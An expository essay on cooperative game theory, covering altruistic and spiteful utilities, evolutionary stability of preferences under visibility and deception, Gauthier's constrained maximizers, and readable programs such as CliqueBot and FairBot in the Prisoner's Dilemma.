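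Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer developed a more general theory in 2016, in which an agent's preferences depend on other agents' personalities. The theory can distinguish a generous agent from one that acts generously only because it expects something in return. Cresto (2026) notes in *Dynamic Logic for Ungrounded Payoffs* that the theory limits how agents' preferences depend on each other, so that neither agent's preferences have to be settled by the other's. If Row cared about Column as much as Column cared about Row, and vice versa, nothing would determine how much either cared. Levine's formula avoids this problem by starting from fixed levels of altruism.

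### Caring about each other's utility

So far, Row has cared about Column's original payoff. It might instead care about Column's utility as a whole, including any pleasure that Column takes in Row's success. *Taking into account another's preferences*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, works through the simplest version. Let *U*1 be Row's private utility, which ignores how Column feels, and *V*1 be Column's. Their full utilities, *U* and *V*, satisfy

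*U* = *U*1 + *aV* and *V* = *V*1 + *bU*.

Each utility refers to the other, but the circle is easy to remove. Putting the second equation into the first gives *U* = *U*1 + *aV*1 + *abU*, so

*U* = (*U*1 + *aV*1) / (1 − *ab*) and *V* = (*V*1 + *bU*1) / (1 − *ab*).

Suppose *a* and *b* are both 1/2, and the private utilities are the original numbers of the running game. If both agents cooperate, each has a full utility of 4.5/0.75 = 6. Row's 6 is the sum of 3 from its own payoff, 1.5 from Column's, 0.75 from Column's pleasure in Row's payoff, and so on, with each term half the last.

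| Outcome | Row's utility if it cares about Column's payoff | Row's utility if each cares about the other's full utility |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4.5 | 6 |
| Row defects alone | 4 | 5.33 |
| Row cooperates alone | 2 | 2.67 |
| Both defect | 1.5 | 2 |

Every number in the last column is 4/3 times the number beside it, so the two columns represent the same preferences. As long as *ab* is below 1, changing *b*, the weight Column puts on Row, only multiplies all of Row's utilities by the same positive number. Row's choices therefore don't depend on *b*, though the person who started the discussion felt that they should. Row cooperates if *a* is above 1/3, even if Column doesn't care about Row at all. Caring about each other's full utility thus gives no more protection against exploitation than simple altruism does.

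It also creates a new difficulty, because the equations make sense only if *ab* is below 1. If *a* and *b* are both 1 and both agents cooperate, the equations become *U* = 3 + *V* and *V* = 3 + *U*, which no numbers satisfy. If both weights are 2, the equations have an absurd solution in which each agent gets −3 from mutual cooperation and −1 from mutual defection. Two agents who like their own payoffs and each other's happiness would then prefer the outcome that gives them both lower payoffs. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra 2020) quotes an explanation that the economist David Pearce gave in 1983. If Row's private utility falls by 1, Column's utility falls by 2, which lowers Row's by a further 4, and so on. The drops keep doubling, so they never converge to the solution of the equations.

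The condition applies to the product of the weights, so one weight can be large. In an example from the LessWrong discussion, one person has a weight of 50 and the other a weight of 0.01. The product is 0.5, and the couple nearly always do what the second person privately wants. The condition also doesn't require comparing the agents' utilities. Multiplying all of Column's utilities by 100 divides *a* by 100 and multiplies *b* by 100, so *ab* stays the same.

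Weights can also be negative. If Row likes Column with a weight of 2 and Column dislikes Row with a weight of −2, *ab* is −4, which is below 1. The equations then have a single solution, and Row still prefers more of both private utilities. But if the agents start with slightly wrong estimates of each other's utility and correct them in turn, each full round of corrections multiplies the error by −4. *Affective interdependence and welfare* (Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis, 2023) shows that such corrections converge only if *ab* is between −1 and 1.

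Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, studied when equations like these give any number of people definite utility functions over outcomes. Bergstrom's condition, which is based on matrices with a dominant diagonal, is roughly that the utilities can be rescaled so that the weights each person puts on all the others add up to less than 1. For two benevolent agents, this again means *ab* must be below 1. With three agents, it is not enough for each pair to meet that condition. Suppose each of three agents puts a weight of 0.6 on each of the others. The product for every pair is 0.36, but if each agent has a private utility of 1, the equations give each a full utility of −5.

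In some cases, the equations leave the agents' preferences undetermined. Cresto describes "perfect lovers", who are fully satisfied with an outcome if and only if they believe their partner is, and otherwise get nothing from it. If Row and Column are both perfect lovers, each outcome could be worth 1 to both or 0 to both, so a game with four outcomes has 16 possible payoff tables. They may coordinate on one of these tables, but until they do, they have no utility functions to observe. If a perfect lover meets a "perfect hater", who is satisfied if and only if the partner is not, no table of zeros and ones is possible.

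One participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed avoiding these problems by having each agent care only about the other's private utility. Row would then maximise *U*1 + *aV*1, and Column would maximise *V*1 + *bU*1. This gives the same preferences as the original equations when *ab* is below 1, and it still works when *ab* is 1 or more.

### Games in which every equilibrium is efficient

Under some conditions, agents who care about each other's utility never get stuck in an outcome that is worse for all of them than another. Ray and Vohra proved that every equilibrium is Pareto-efficient in what they call games of love and hate, which satisfy four assumptions:

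- Each agent's utility depends only on its own action and on the other agents' utilities. What the others do matters to it only through how well off they are.
- For any given action, an agent's utility changes continuously as the others' utilities change.
- For every combination of actions, exactly one set of utilities satisfies all the equations, and the feedback between agents cannot make utilities grow without limit. Ray and Vohra call this coherence.
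- Coherence also holds among the remaining agents when the utilities of some agents are held fixed. This matters only when there are three or more agents.

The agents may love each other, hate each other, or feel a mix of both. If all their feelings are positive, one combination of utilities is at least as good for everyone as any other they could reach, and every equilibrium produces it.

The general proof is long, but a simple case of the two equations above shows why the result holds. Suppose *U*1 depends only on Row's action, *V*1 depends only on Column's, and *ab* is below 1. Then Row does best by maximizing *U*1 whatever Column does, and Column does best by maximizing *V*1 whatever Row does. Any other pair of actions lowers *U*1 by some *r* ≥ 0 and *V*1 by some *c* ≥ 0. This changes Row's utility by −(*r* + *ac*)/(1 − *ab*) and Column's by −(*c* + *br*)/(1 − *ab*). If *a* and *b* are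 both positive, both agents lose. If only one is negative, the agent with the positive weight cannot gain. If both are negative, Row gains only if *r* is less than |*a*|*c*, and Column gains only if *c* is less than |*b*|*r*. Both conditions can hold only if *ab* is greater than 1, which we have assumed is false, so no change can benefit both agents.

Ray and Vohra's coherence condition is stricter than this argument needs. As Heifetz and colleagues point out, in the two-agent example it requires both *a* and *b* to be between −1 and 1. They proved the result under a weaker condition, which here requires only that *ab* be below 1, though they assume that utilities change smoothly.

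The result fails when hatred is too intense. Ray and Vohra give Bergstrom's example of two enemies, Hatfield and McCoy. Each can drink any amount of whiskey from 0 to 1, and his utility is the amount he drinks minus twice the other's utility. Solving the two equations gives each man a utility of minus one-third of his own whiskey plus two-thirds of his enemy's. Each therefore drinks nothing and gets a utility of 0, although each would get 1/3 if both drank the maximum.

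The running Prisoner's Dilemma has the same structure if its payoffs are described this way. Suppose Row's utility is 12 − 3*V* when it cooperates and 4 − 3*V* when it defects, where *V* is Column's utility, and Column's utility depends on Row's in the same way. The only solution is a utility of 3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 4 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects. These are the payoffs of the running game, so Row and Column behave as if they hated each other with a weight of −3. The product of the weights is 9, far above 1. Ray and Vohra show that any description of a Prisoner's Dilemma in terms of the agents' utilities must violate either coherence or continuity.

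It is more natural to say that Column's action affects Row's payoff directly, whether or not Row cares how well off Column is. Agents cannot remove this effect just by adopting some concern for each other. If Row and Column each add a fifth of the other's full utility to their own payoff, *ab* is only 0.04. Each still defects, because the weight it gives the other's utility is below 1/3. They end up with 1 each by their original functions, although both their original and adopted functions rank mutual cooperation higher.

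A similar problem arises when agents draw on a shared resource. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, two people share a fixed amount of a good, and each person's private utility is the logarithm of their share. Suppose Row has 80% of it and cannot give any away. If Row's weight on Column's utility is above 1/4 and the product of their weights on each other's utility is below 1, both would benefit from moving a little of Row's share to Column. Neither can make this change alone, so their affection for each other does not lead to an efficient division.

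## Which preferences survive when everyone can see them?

The preferences in a population can also change without any agent choosing to change its own. Agents that do well may have more offspring, or others may imitate them, and their preferences then become more common. When preferences are fully visible and newcomers can have any preferences, this process undermines any population whose members could all earn more by acting differently. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can last under these conditions, but only among agents with very particular preferences. Cooperation is harder to sustain when agents sometimes fail to see their partners' preferences.

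### How preferences spread

In ordinary evolutionary game theory, each agent inherits a fixed way of acting, and actions that earn more become more common. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992 that agents inherit utility functions instead. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, single out their paper as especially influential. It described "an evolutionary process where preferences are determined as evolutionarily stable." In their model, agents meet in pairs and act on their utility functions, and the utility functions of those who earn higher material payoffs become more common. Economists call this the indirect evolutionary approach, because preferences affect survival only through the behaviour they lead to.

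Suppose now that the numbers in the running Prisoner's Dilemma are material payoffs and that every agent is selfish, meaning its utility is its own material payoff. Everyone defects and earns 1. Then a few newcomers arrive with assurance preferences. A newcomer defects when it sees that its partner is selfish, and earns 1, but two newcomers can cooperate and earn 3 each. If newcomers make up 2% of the population, they average 1.04 and the selfish agents average 1, so the newcomers' share grows. Alger and Weibull use a similar example to show that selfishness is unstable when preferences are visible. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) likewise argues that evolved concern for others can produce cooperation in a single encounter, as reciprocity does over many encounters.

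Many models let only a few kinds of preferences compete, and the result depends on which kinds are included. In the quantity game, for instance, sellers that differ only in how much they overvalue a sale end up earning 11.52 each, although they could each earn 18.

Bullies can also survive when they compete with few other kinds of agent. In the Greek debt example, suppose that some agents are selfish and the others are bullies, who always refuse to give way. A selfish agent gives way when it sees a bully, so the bully gets 3 and the selfish agent gets 1. When two bullies meet, both get nothing. Two selfish agents average 1.5 each if each gives way half the time. Both kinds then earn 1.2 on average when bullies make up 60% of the population. According to Alger and Weibull, such mixtures are stable in games of this type if the only possible agents are selfish ones and ones committed to a single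 action.

### When newcomers can have any preferences

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya removed such restrictions in 2007. In their model, members of a very large population meet in random pairs to play a symmetric game, in which both players have the same finite set of actions and the same payoffs. An agent's type is its utility function, which can assign any numbers to the possible pairs of actions. When agents can see each other's preferences, each pair of types plays a Nash equilibrium for their own utility functions, but this need not be an equilibrium in material payoffs.

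A state of the population consists of the share of each type and the way the types behave. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya call it stable if it meets two conditions:

- All the types present earn the same average material payoff.
- If a small enough group with any new utility function arrives, the newcomers do not earn more than the incumbents, and the incumbents' behaviour stays close to what it was.

The second condition is demanding because interactions between newcomers and incumbents may have several equilibria, and the incumbents must be safe in all of them, since the population may not settle on the one that suits them. When preferences are visible, though, the model assumes that incumbents keep treating each other as before.

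Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya call a strategy efficient if no other strategy would earn more when both players used it. They proved that only efficient strategies can be stable when preferences are fully visible. If an efficient strategy is also the only best response to itself in material payoffs, it is stable.

Hi-Lo shows why inefficient outcomes don't last. Suppose that everyone plays Low and earns 1. Newcomers arrive who get a utility of 20 instead of 10 when both players choose High, which makes them visibly different. They play Low with incumbents, because that is the best response to Low, but play High with each other and earn 10. If they make up 1% of the population, they average 1.09 while the incumbents still earn 1. As the newcomers become more common, they meet each other more often, and their advantage grows.

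Arthur Robson described this mechanism in 1990 and called it the secret handshake. The newcomers behave exactly like incumbents except when they recognise one of their own. They won't necessarily play High together, since both playing Low is also an equilibrium for them. But a population stuck at Low is always vulnerable to newcomers that do play High together, while a population that already plays High is safe because no pair can earn more than 10 each.

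The same mechanism would destabilize the populations of sellers and bullies. Newcomers could act like the incumbent sellers except when matched with each other, when each would sell 3 units and earn 18. Other newcomers could act like bullies towards everyone else but give way to each other, each earning 2 where two bullies would earn nothing. Both populations lasted only because their models left out such newcomers.

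Hidden preferences have almost the opposite effect. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that when nobody can see anyone's type, a stable population must play a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. Otherwise, newcomers who preferred a more profitable action could take it without their partners noticing. A strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by changing its action alone, is always stable, so Low survives in Hi-Lo. Newcomers who always play High cannot tell which partners will do the same, so they earn more than the incumbents only if they make up over 1/11 of the population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish newcomer earns 4 from each hidden cooperator, so only mutual defection is stable.

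Some games have no stable outcome even when preferences are fully visible. If a lone defector in the running game got 7 instead of 4, two partners would earn more in total when only one of them defected, with 7 between them instead of the 6 from mutual cooperation. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, allow newcomers of several types to arrive together. The newcomers can use their visible differences to decide who defects, so that each type defects half the time against the others and averages 3.5. They would displace a population of mutual cooperators, and any other population could be displaced too. A stable outcome becomes possible if something else assigns the roles, such as a coin toss before each match.

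### Which cooperators survive in the Prisoner's Dilemma

If both players in the running game cooperate with probability *x*, each earns 1 + 2*x* on average. This is highest when both always cooperate, so only mutual cooperation can be stable when preferences are fully visible. Even then, some kinds of cooperators are not stable.

Suppose the incumbents have assurance preferences with a utility of 2 for defecting alone, and cooperate with each other. A newcomer indifferent between all outcomes can exploit them by cooperating just often enough to keep them cooperating, which earns it 3.5 on average. Because newcomers are rare, nearly all their partners are incumbents. The population is therefore unstable, since newcomers average about 3.5 overall while incumbents average about 3.

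More generally, if an incumbent's utility for defecting alone is *t*, the newcomer needs to cooperate only with probability 1/(4 − *t*) and can earn 4 − 1/(4 − *t*), which is more than 3 whenever *t* is below 3. If *t* is above 3, two incumbents cannot cooperate in equilibrium, because each would want to defect. The incumbents are therefore safe only if *t* is exactly 3.

An agent with a *t* of 3 is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when its partner is certain to cooperate, but it strictly prefers to defect if there is any chance that its partner will defect. Such an incumbent will therefore defect against a newcomer that sometimes defects, and the newcomer will earn at most 1. A newcomer that always cooperates can earn at most 3 from the incumbent, and newcomers can average no more than 3 with each other. Heller and Mohlin's proof that cooperation can be stable uses incumbents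 with the same preferences.

Agents with these preferences resist exploitation because they have no positive reason to cooperate. For them, defecting weakly dominates cooperating, meaning that it is never worse and sometimes better. Two such agents will cooperate only if each is certain that the other will.

### Preferences that are visible only some of the time

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also studied partial visibility, where each agent sees its partner's type with probability *p* and otherwise knows only how common each type is. The agent does not know whether its partner has seen the agent's type. An outcome that is both efficient and a strict equilibrium in material payoffs, such as High in Hi-Lo, is stable at every level of visibility.

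Handshakes become less profitable when recognition is unreliable. In Hi-Lo, suppose each newcomer plays High only when it recognises the other as a newcomer, which happens independently with probability *p*. Two newcomers both play High with probability *p*² and get 10 each, or both play Low with probability (1 − *p*)² and get 1 each. If only one recognises the other, they fail to coordinate and get nothing. They therefore average 10*p*² + (1 − *p*)² from each other, which exceeds the 1 they would get by always playing Low only if *p* is above 2/11.

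In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is efficient, but the only equilibrium in material payoffs is mutual defection, which is inefficient. Heller and Mohlin report that neither outcome is stable at any level of visibility *p* strictly between 0 and 1, even 99%.

Cooperation fails because the only incumbents that resist exploitation cooperate only when they are certain that their partner will too. Suppose that a few newcomers who always defect join a population of agents with a *t* of 3. An incumbent that cannot see its partner's type now faces a small risk of meeting a defector, so it defects. An incumbent that sees its partner is another incumbent also defects, because its partner may not have seen its type and would then defect. Cooperation therefore collapses throughout the population. Incumbents with a *t* below 3 would tolerate the small risk, but newcomers could exploit them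 as before.

Mutual defection is unstable because of the handshake. Suppose newcomers who are indifferent between all outcomes cooperate when they recognise each other and defect otherwise. When two of them meet, each cooperates with probability *p*, so they average 1 + 2*p* from each other and 1 from everyone else. The incumbents average only 1, so the newcomers do better whenever *p* is positive. Unlike in Hi-Lo, failed recognition does not cancel the benefit, because one newcomer's loss from cooperating alone is smaller than the other's gain. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (Tu and Juang, 2018) gives a similar example in which mutual defection is unstable however rarely agents see each other's preferences.

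The definition of stability rules out a population if any newcomers could upset it in any equilibrium, even newcomers that may never appear. When the definition rules out every population, it doesn't predict how often agents will cooperate, so instability does not mean that cooperation will be rare. Heller and Mohlin suggest studying such cases with weaker definitions or with models of change over time.

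Tu and Juang also studied agents who always occupy different roles, such as buyers and sellers, and so belong to separate populations. With full visibility, every stable outcome is still Pareto-efficient. With slightly less than full visibility, an outcome may be stable even though a change would benefit one population without harming the other. Newcomers in the population with nothing to gain would have no advantage over its incumbents, and imperfect recognition might leave them worse off. Only changes that would make everyone strictly better off are then sure to upset an outcome.

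### Preferences about the partner's type

In all these results, an agent's utility depends on what the two players do but not on who its partner is. But agents might also want to cooperate with their own kind and defect against everyone else. Florian Herold and Christoph Kuzmics allowed such preferences in 2009. According to Heller and Mohlin's summary, they found that with full or almost full visibility, any symmetric outcome can be stable if it gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself.

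Such preferences make cooperation in the running game much more robust. An incumbent that cannot see its partner's type still cooperates, because its partner is almost certainly another incumbent. A newcomer that always defects earns 1 from incumbents that recognise it and 4 from those that do not, so it averages 4 − 3*p*, where *p* is the probability of recognition. This is less than the 3 that incumbents earn from each other whenever *p* is above 1/3, so the cooperators can survive even if they fail to recognise newcomers more than half the time.

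But these preferences also protect bad outcomes. Suppose that incumbents cooperate with each other only a quarter of the time, earning 1.5, and always defect against other types. Newcomers that always cooperate with each other earn 3 when they meet, but at most 1 against incumbents. They earn more than incumbents overall only if they make up more than a fifth of the population. The handshake no longer works for small groups because newcomers can't pass as incumbents when they meet them.

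### Deception

A newcomer could avoid punishment by disguising its preferences. Heller and Mohlin therefore let the ability to deceive evolve together with preferences. Each agent has a level of cognitive sophistication, and higher levels use more resources, as larger brains need more energy. When two agents of different levels meet, the more sophisticated one has some chance of deceiving the other. If the deception succeeds, the deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what the deceiver will do. If the deception fails, or if the two agents have the same level, each sees the other's preferences.

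Heller and Mohlin define the effective cost of deception as the smallest ratio, across the higher levels, of a level's extra cost to its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level. In games where a player has some action that always keeps its opponent below the efficient payoff, an efficient outcome can be stable if and only if the effective cost is at least the gain from deviating alone. Defecting is such an action in the running game. A player there gains 1 by defecting against a cooperator, so cooperation can be stable only if the effective cost is at least 1.

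For example, suppose that only one higher level could be worthwhile, and that it reduces a deceiver's payoff by 0.3 and succeeds half the time, for an effective cost of 0.6. A deceiver among cooperators gets 4 from the half of its partners it fools and 3 from the rest, an average of 3.5. Subtracting 0.3 leaves 3.2, which is more than the cooperators' 3, so deceivers spread. If deception succeeded only a quarter of the time, the effective cost would be 1.2 and a deceiver would be left with 2.95, less than the cooperators get.

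When cooperation is stable in this model, no agent is able to deceive others, because that ability would lower the agent's payoff and using it would gain nothing. If the ability lowers payoffs too little, no population is stable. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that the population might then cycle endlessly between naive cooperators and a mixture of more and less sophisticated agents who often do badly together.

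Their model makes deception very powerful, since the victim believes whatever it hears and never learns from other victims' experience. Weaker deception would presumably threaten cooperation less. But the model also assumes that agents who are not deceived see each other's preferences perfectly. Without that assumption, cooperation is unstable no matter how much deception reduces the deceiver's payoff, for the reasons given above.

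### Meeting one's own kind

Cooperation can survive among agents whose preferences are completely hidden if they meet partners like themselves more often than they would by chance. This often happens when people learn their values from family or neighbours and then deal mostly with the same people. In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2012) measure this tendency with an index of assortativity, σ, which runs from 0 when agents meet at random to 1 when they meet only their own kind.

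If π(*x*, *y*) is the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*, Alger and Weibull's theorem picks out agents who maximise

(1 − σ) π(*x*, *y*) + σ π(*x*, *x*).

The first part of the sum is ordinary self-interest. The second is what the agent would get if its partner acted as it does, which Alger and Weibull compare to Kant's rule of acting only as one could want everyone to act. The weight on this moral part equals the index of assortativity, σ, because rare newcomers who play *x* in a population that plays *y* meet their own kind with probability σ and incumbents the rest of the time, so their average payoff is exactly this sum. Incumbents who maximise the sum therefore already do what would be best for any newcomer, and newcomers cannot do better by acting differently.

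In the running game, switching from defecting to cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1, whatever its partner does, but would raise it by 2 if both agents switched. Agents of this kind cooperate when 2σ > 1 − σ, or σ > 1/3. A rare defector among them would earn 4 − 3σ. This matches the result for agents who defect against outsiders, except that the chance of meeting one's own kind replaces the chance of being recognised. In both cases, defectors must face defection often enough to cancel what they gain from cooperators.

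When agents meet at random, σ is 0 and selfishness survives, as in Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's results for hidden preferences. Agents with moral preferences of this kind generally violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, because π(*x*, *x*) need not change in proportion to the probability of an action. The running game is an exception.

If agents can choose their partners, visible preferences can bring similar agents together. Wang and Wu (2025), in *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, found that preferences can be stable in this setting if they combine efficiency with a liking for partners of one's own type. Another version of the paper explains why simpler preferences can fail. Selfish agents are hard to exploit, but may get stuck in inefficient outcomes with each other. Agents who care only about the total payoff reach efficient outcomes, but may accept a small share of it.

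### The cost of complicated preferences

The secret handshake requires newcomers to recognise their partners' types and treat them differently. If this flexibility carries a fitness penalty, a simpler population might resist the newcomers. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, by DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, develops this objection.

In Hi-Lo, suppose that being able to use the handshake lowers an agent's payoff by 0.05. Newcomers that make up a fraction ε of the population then earn 1 + 9ε − 0.05 on average, so they do better than agents who always play Low only if ε is above about 0.6%, and smaller groups die out. Such a penalty therefore protects an inefficient population against rare newcomers, but not against a cluster of them.

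DiGiovanni and colleagues analyse a class of games that includes the quantity game, and they also consider agents who ignore their partners' preferences and always take the same action. Without such agents, and if preferences can differ only in the weight they give to the other seller's profit, the stable preferences are the spiteful ones that both sellers would choose for themselves. Each then sells 4.5 and earns 13.5. But if working out a best response reduces an agent's payoff even slightly, agents who always sell 4.5 do slightly better. They are not stable either, because agents who always sell a different quantity can earn more against them. The only stable population consists of agents who always sell 4 and earn 16. Nobody can gain by visibly having different preferences, because these agents would not react to them.

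That seems to rule out altruism and spite, which are common among people. DiGiovanni and colleagues reply that agents play many different games. An agent with fixed actions must learn a separate action for each game, while an agent with a fixed level of altruism or spite can apply the same preferences to all of them. They tested this in simulations with ten agents and two games, one in which high actions helped the other player and one in which they hurt the other player. When each learned action carried a large enough penalty, the population converged on agents with a single level of altruism or spite. If the two games were equally common and their effects equally strong, the agents became altruistic.

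The surviving preferences were not always good for the population. When 90% of the encounters were of the harmful kind, total payoffs were close to the lowest in the simulations. The result also required the penalty for each learned action to be at least a hundred times the penalty for working out best responses. DiGiovanni and colleagues concede that this may look unrealistic, but argue that agents incur the penalty for developing a general method only once, while every new situation adds to the penalty for learning special rules. They suggest that AI systems trained together by trial and error might also develop concern or spite for each other, to the extent that the training meets the model's assumptions, because developers often penalise complexity in such training.

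### Visible AI commitments and hidden preferences

People who can't see one another's preferences may still see the limits on the AI systems that act for them. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population in which some people are selfish and others would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Nobody can see which kind their partner is. Each person chooses either a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which can do what its user wants. Partners see each other's choice of AI and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma.

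Take the running game, and suppose that conditional cooperators get an extra utility of 2, but no extra material payoff, when both sides cooperate. Without AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half the population. If they make up 40%, everyone defects and earns 1. With AI, 62.5% of the conditional cooperators adopt the moral version, so it represents a quarter of the population. The other conditional cooperators can now cooperate safely when they see a moral AI. The material payoffs are:

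| Person | Average material payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with moral AI | 1.2 |
| Conditional cooperator with unconstrained AI | 1.5 |
| Selfish person with unconstrained AI | 1.75 |

Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people earn the most because they can exploit every moral AI they meet. If higher earnings make a type more common, selfishness spreads. The share of conditional cooperators falls towards 20%, half its original level. At that point nobody wants a moral AI any more, so everyone defects again and loses the extra earnings, and the share of cooperators does not recover. If people saw their partner's AI only 80% of the time, they would stop wanting the moral version sooner and the decline would stop at 25%.

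A moral AI is exposed in this way because it cooperates with everyone, like the unconditional altruist in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Ao and Wu show that a right to refuse partners can solve the problem. In one equilibrium, everyone uses a moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Selfish people then adopt it too, because they would otherwise have no partners, and both kinds of people earn 3. But in other equilibria selfish people still earn more, so the right to refuse does not guarantee that cooperative preferences survive.

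## Is it enough to see the utility function, or must the decision procedure be visible too?

An agent with assurance preferences cooperates because it wants different things than a selfish agent does. But two agents with the same utility function may also act differently if they use different decision procedures. To predict what they will do, an observer has to know both the utility function and the decision procedure.

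### Constrained maximizers

The philosopher David Gauthier compared two such agents in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). A straightforward maximizer always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximizer cooperates with partners it believes are also constrained maximizers, if it expects to do better this way than if nobody cooperated. With everyone else, it acts like a straightforward maximizer.

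In the running game, both kinds of maximizer get 3 from mutual cooperation and 4 from defecting against a cooperator. Unlike an agent with assurance preferences, a constrained maximizer prefers the 4, but it still cooperates with a partner of its own kind. If everyone's decision procedure is visible, two constrained maximizers get 3 each and every other pair gets 1 each. If only utility functions are visible, the two kinds look identical, so a constrained maximizer cannot tell which partners to cooperate with.

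Gauthier described people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance, but not perfectly. Suppose constrained maximizers are a share *r* of the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, the constrained maximizer wrongly cooperates with probability *q*.

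Gauthier used payoffs of 0 for cooperating alone, 1/3 for mutual defection, 2/3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for defecting alone. A constrained maximizer gets 1/3 by default. It gains another 1/3 when it cooperates with its own kind, which happens with probability *rp*, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximizer exploits it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*. A straightforward maximizer also gets 1/3 by default, and gains 2/3 with probability *rq*. The constrained maximizer therefore does better if

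*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 2*rq*, or *p*/*q* > (*r* + 1)/*r*.

With the payoffs of the running game, the same steps give *p*/*q* > (2*r* + 1)/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximizers | Ratio *p*/*q* needed, Gauthier's payoffs | Ratio *p*/*q* needed, running game |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 6 |
| 50% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Constrained maximizers who cooperated with everyone would have a ratio of 1, which is never enough. When they are rare, they need to be very good at telling partners apart, because nearly everyone they meet would exploit them. If they recognise each other two-thirds of the time and straightforward maximizers fool them one-fifth of the time, the ratio is 3.3. They then do better than straightforward maximizers if they make up more than 3/7 of the population with Gauthier's payoffs, or more than 3/14 in the running game.

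Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this calculation by allowing for accidental exploitation, as when one constrained maximizer recognises another that fails to recognise it. Franssen still found the argument defective, because it arguably works only for a single agent joining a population of simple rule-followers. The formula treats *r* as given, but in a population of rational agents *r* depends on what everyone chooses. If everyone starts as a straightforward maximizer, an agent that switches to constrained maximization alone has nobody to cooperate with and is occasionally exploited. Rational agents may therefore never form a mixed population, even if the formula favours constrained maximization in one.

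### Is it rational to act on the disposition?

Suppose Row has become a constrained maximizer, has recognised Column as another, and is confident that Column will cooperate. Row would get 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Critics accept that Row may benefit from being the kind of agent that cooperates here, but argue that cooperating is still irrational when the time comes, because Row knowingly picks the option that is worse for itself.

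Gauthier replied that rationality applies first to dispositions. If an agent expects to do at least as well with a disposition as with any alternative, the disposition is rational, and so are the choices that express it. An agent ready to defect at the last moment would not be a constrained maximizer, and its partners would often notice this and defect first.

This reply explains why constrained maximizers do well, but not why each act that follows from a rational disposition should also be rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit had described a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that an armed robber's threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make everything he does under its influence rational. The dispute is about whether a reason to have a disposition is also a reason to act on it, which Gauthier's calculation cannot settle.

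One can avoid the question by separating whoever chooses the procedure from whatever carries it out. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) analyses such situations from the perspective of principals who design policies for their agents. A principal makes an ordinary strategic choice among programs, based on the results it expects from each. The chosen program then runs, so nobody has to decide whether to keep to a disposition.

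### Programs that read each other

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs that can read one another. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. If both principals submit it, each gets 3. A principal that submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither can gain by switching. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot and reports that J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee had already described the same idea in the 1980s.

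CliqueBot cooperates with its copy even if the other principal's preferences are unknown, because it never uses a utility function. No program can exploit it. In this case, a visible procedure can replace visible preferences, but not the reverse.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain a wide range of payoffs in equilibrium. The players can get any pair of average payoffs that they could reach by choosing their actions independently, perhaps at random, as long as each gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Each program plays its part if the other player's program is the agreed one, and otherwise acts to keep the other player's payoff as low as possible.

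In the running game, each player can guarantee a payoff of at least 1. The players could therefore submit programs that make Row always cooperate and Column cooperate only 40% of the time. Row would get 1.2 on average and Column 3.6, and a player who submitted a different program would get at most 1.

Some program equilibria are worse for both players than an equilibrium of the original game. In the Greek debt example, suppose both sides submit a program that gives way 30% of the time to an exact copy and never gives way to anything else. Each side averages 1.02, and neither can gain by switching programs alone, because the other side would then never give way and the switcher would get at most 1. The original game has an equilibrium in which each side gives way half the time and averages 1.5. Readable programs make good outcomes possible, but the principals still have to agree on which programs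 to write.

Even principals who both want mutual cooperation can fail to achieve it with CliqueBot. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, the program defects against a version of itself with an irrelevant change, such as an added comment. A program could include a list of acceptable partners, but its author would have to think of them all in advance.

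A program might instead simulate its opponent and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever. To solve this, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 a program that cooperates without running a simulation with some small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its action. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 1/ε steps on average. It always ends in cooperation, which the programs then copy back up the chain. With ε at 1%, a program that always defects would get only 1.03 on average against Oesterheld's program.

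### Programs that look for proofs

Barasz and colleagues studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as these axioms prove only true statements.

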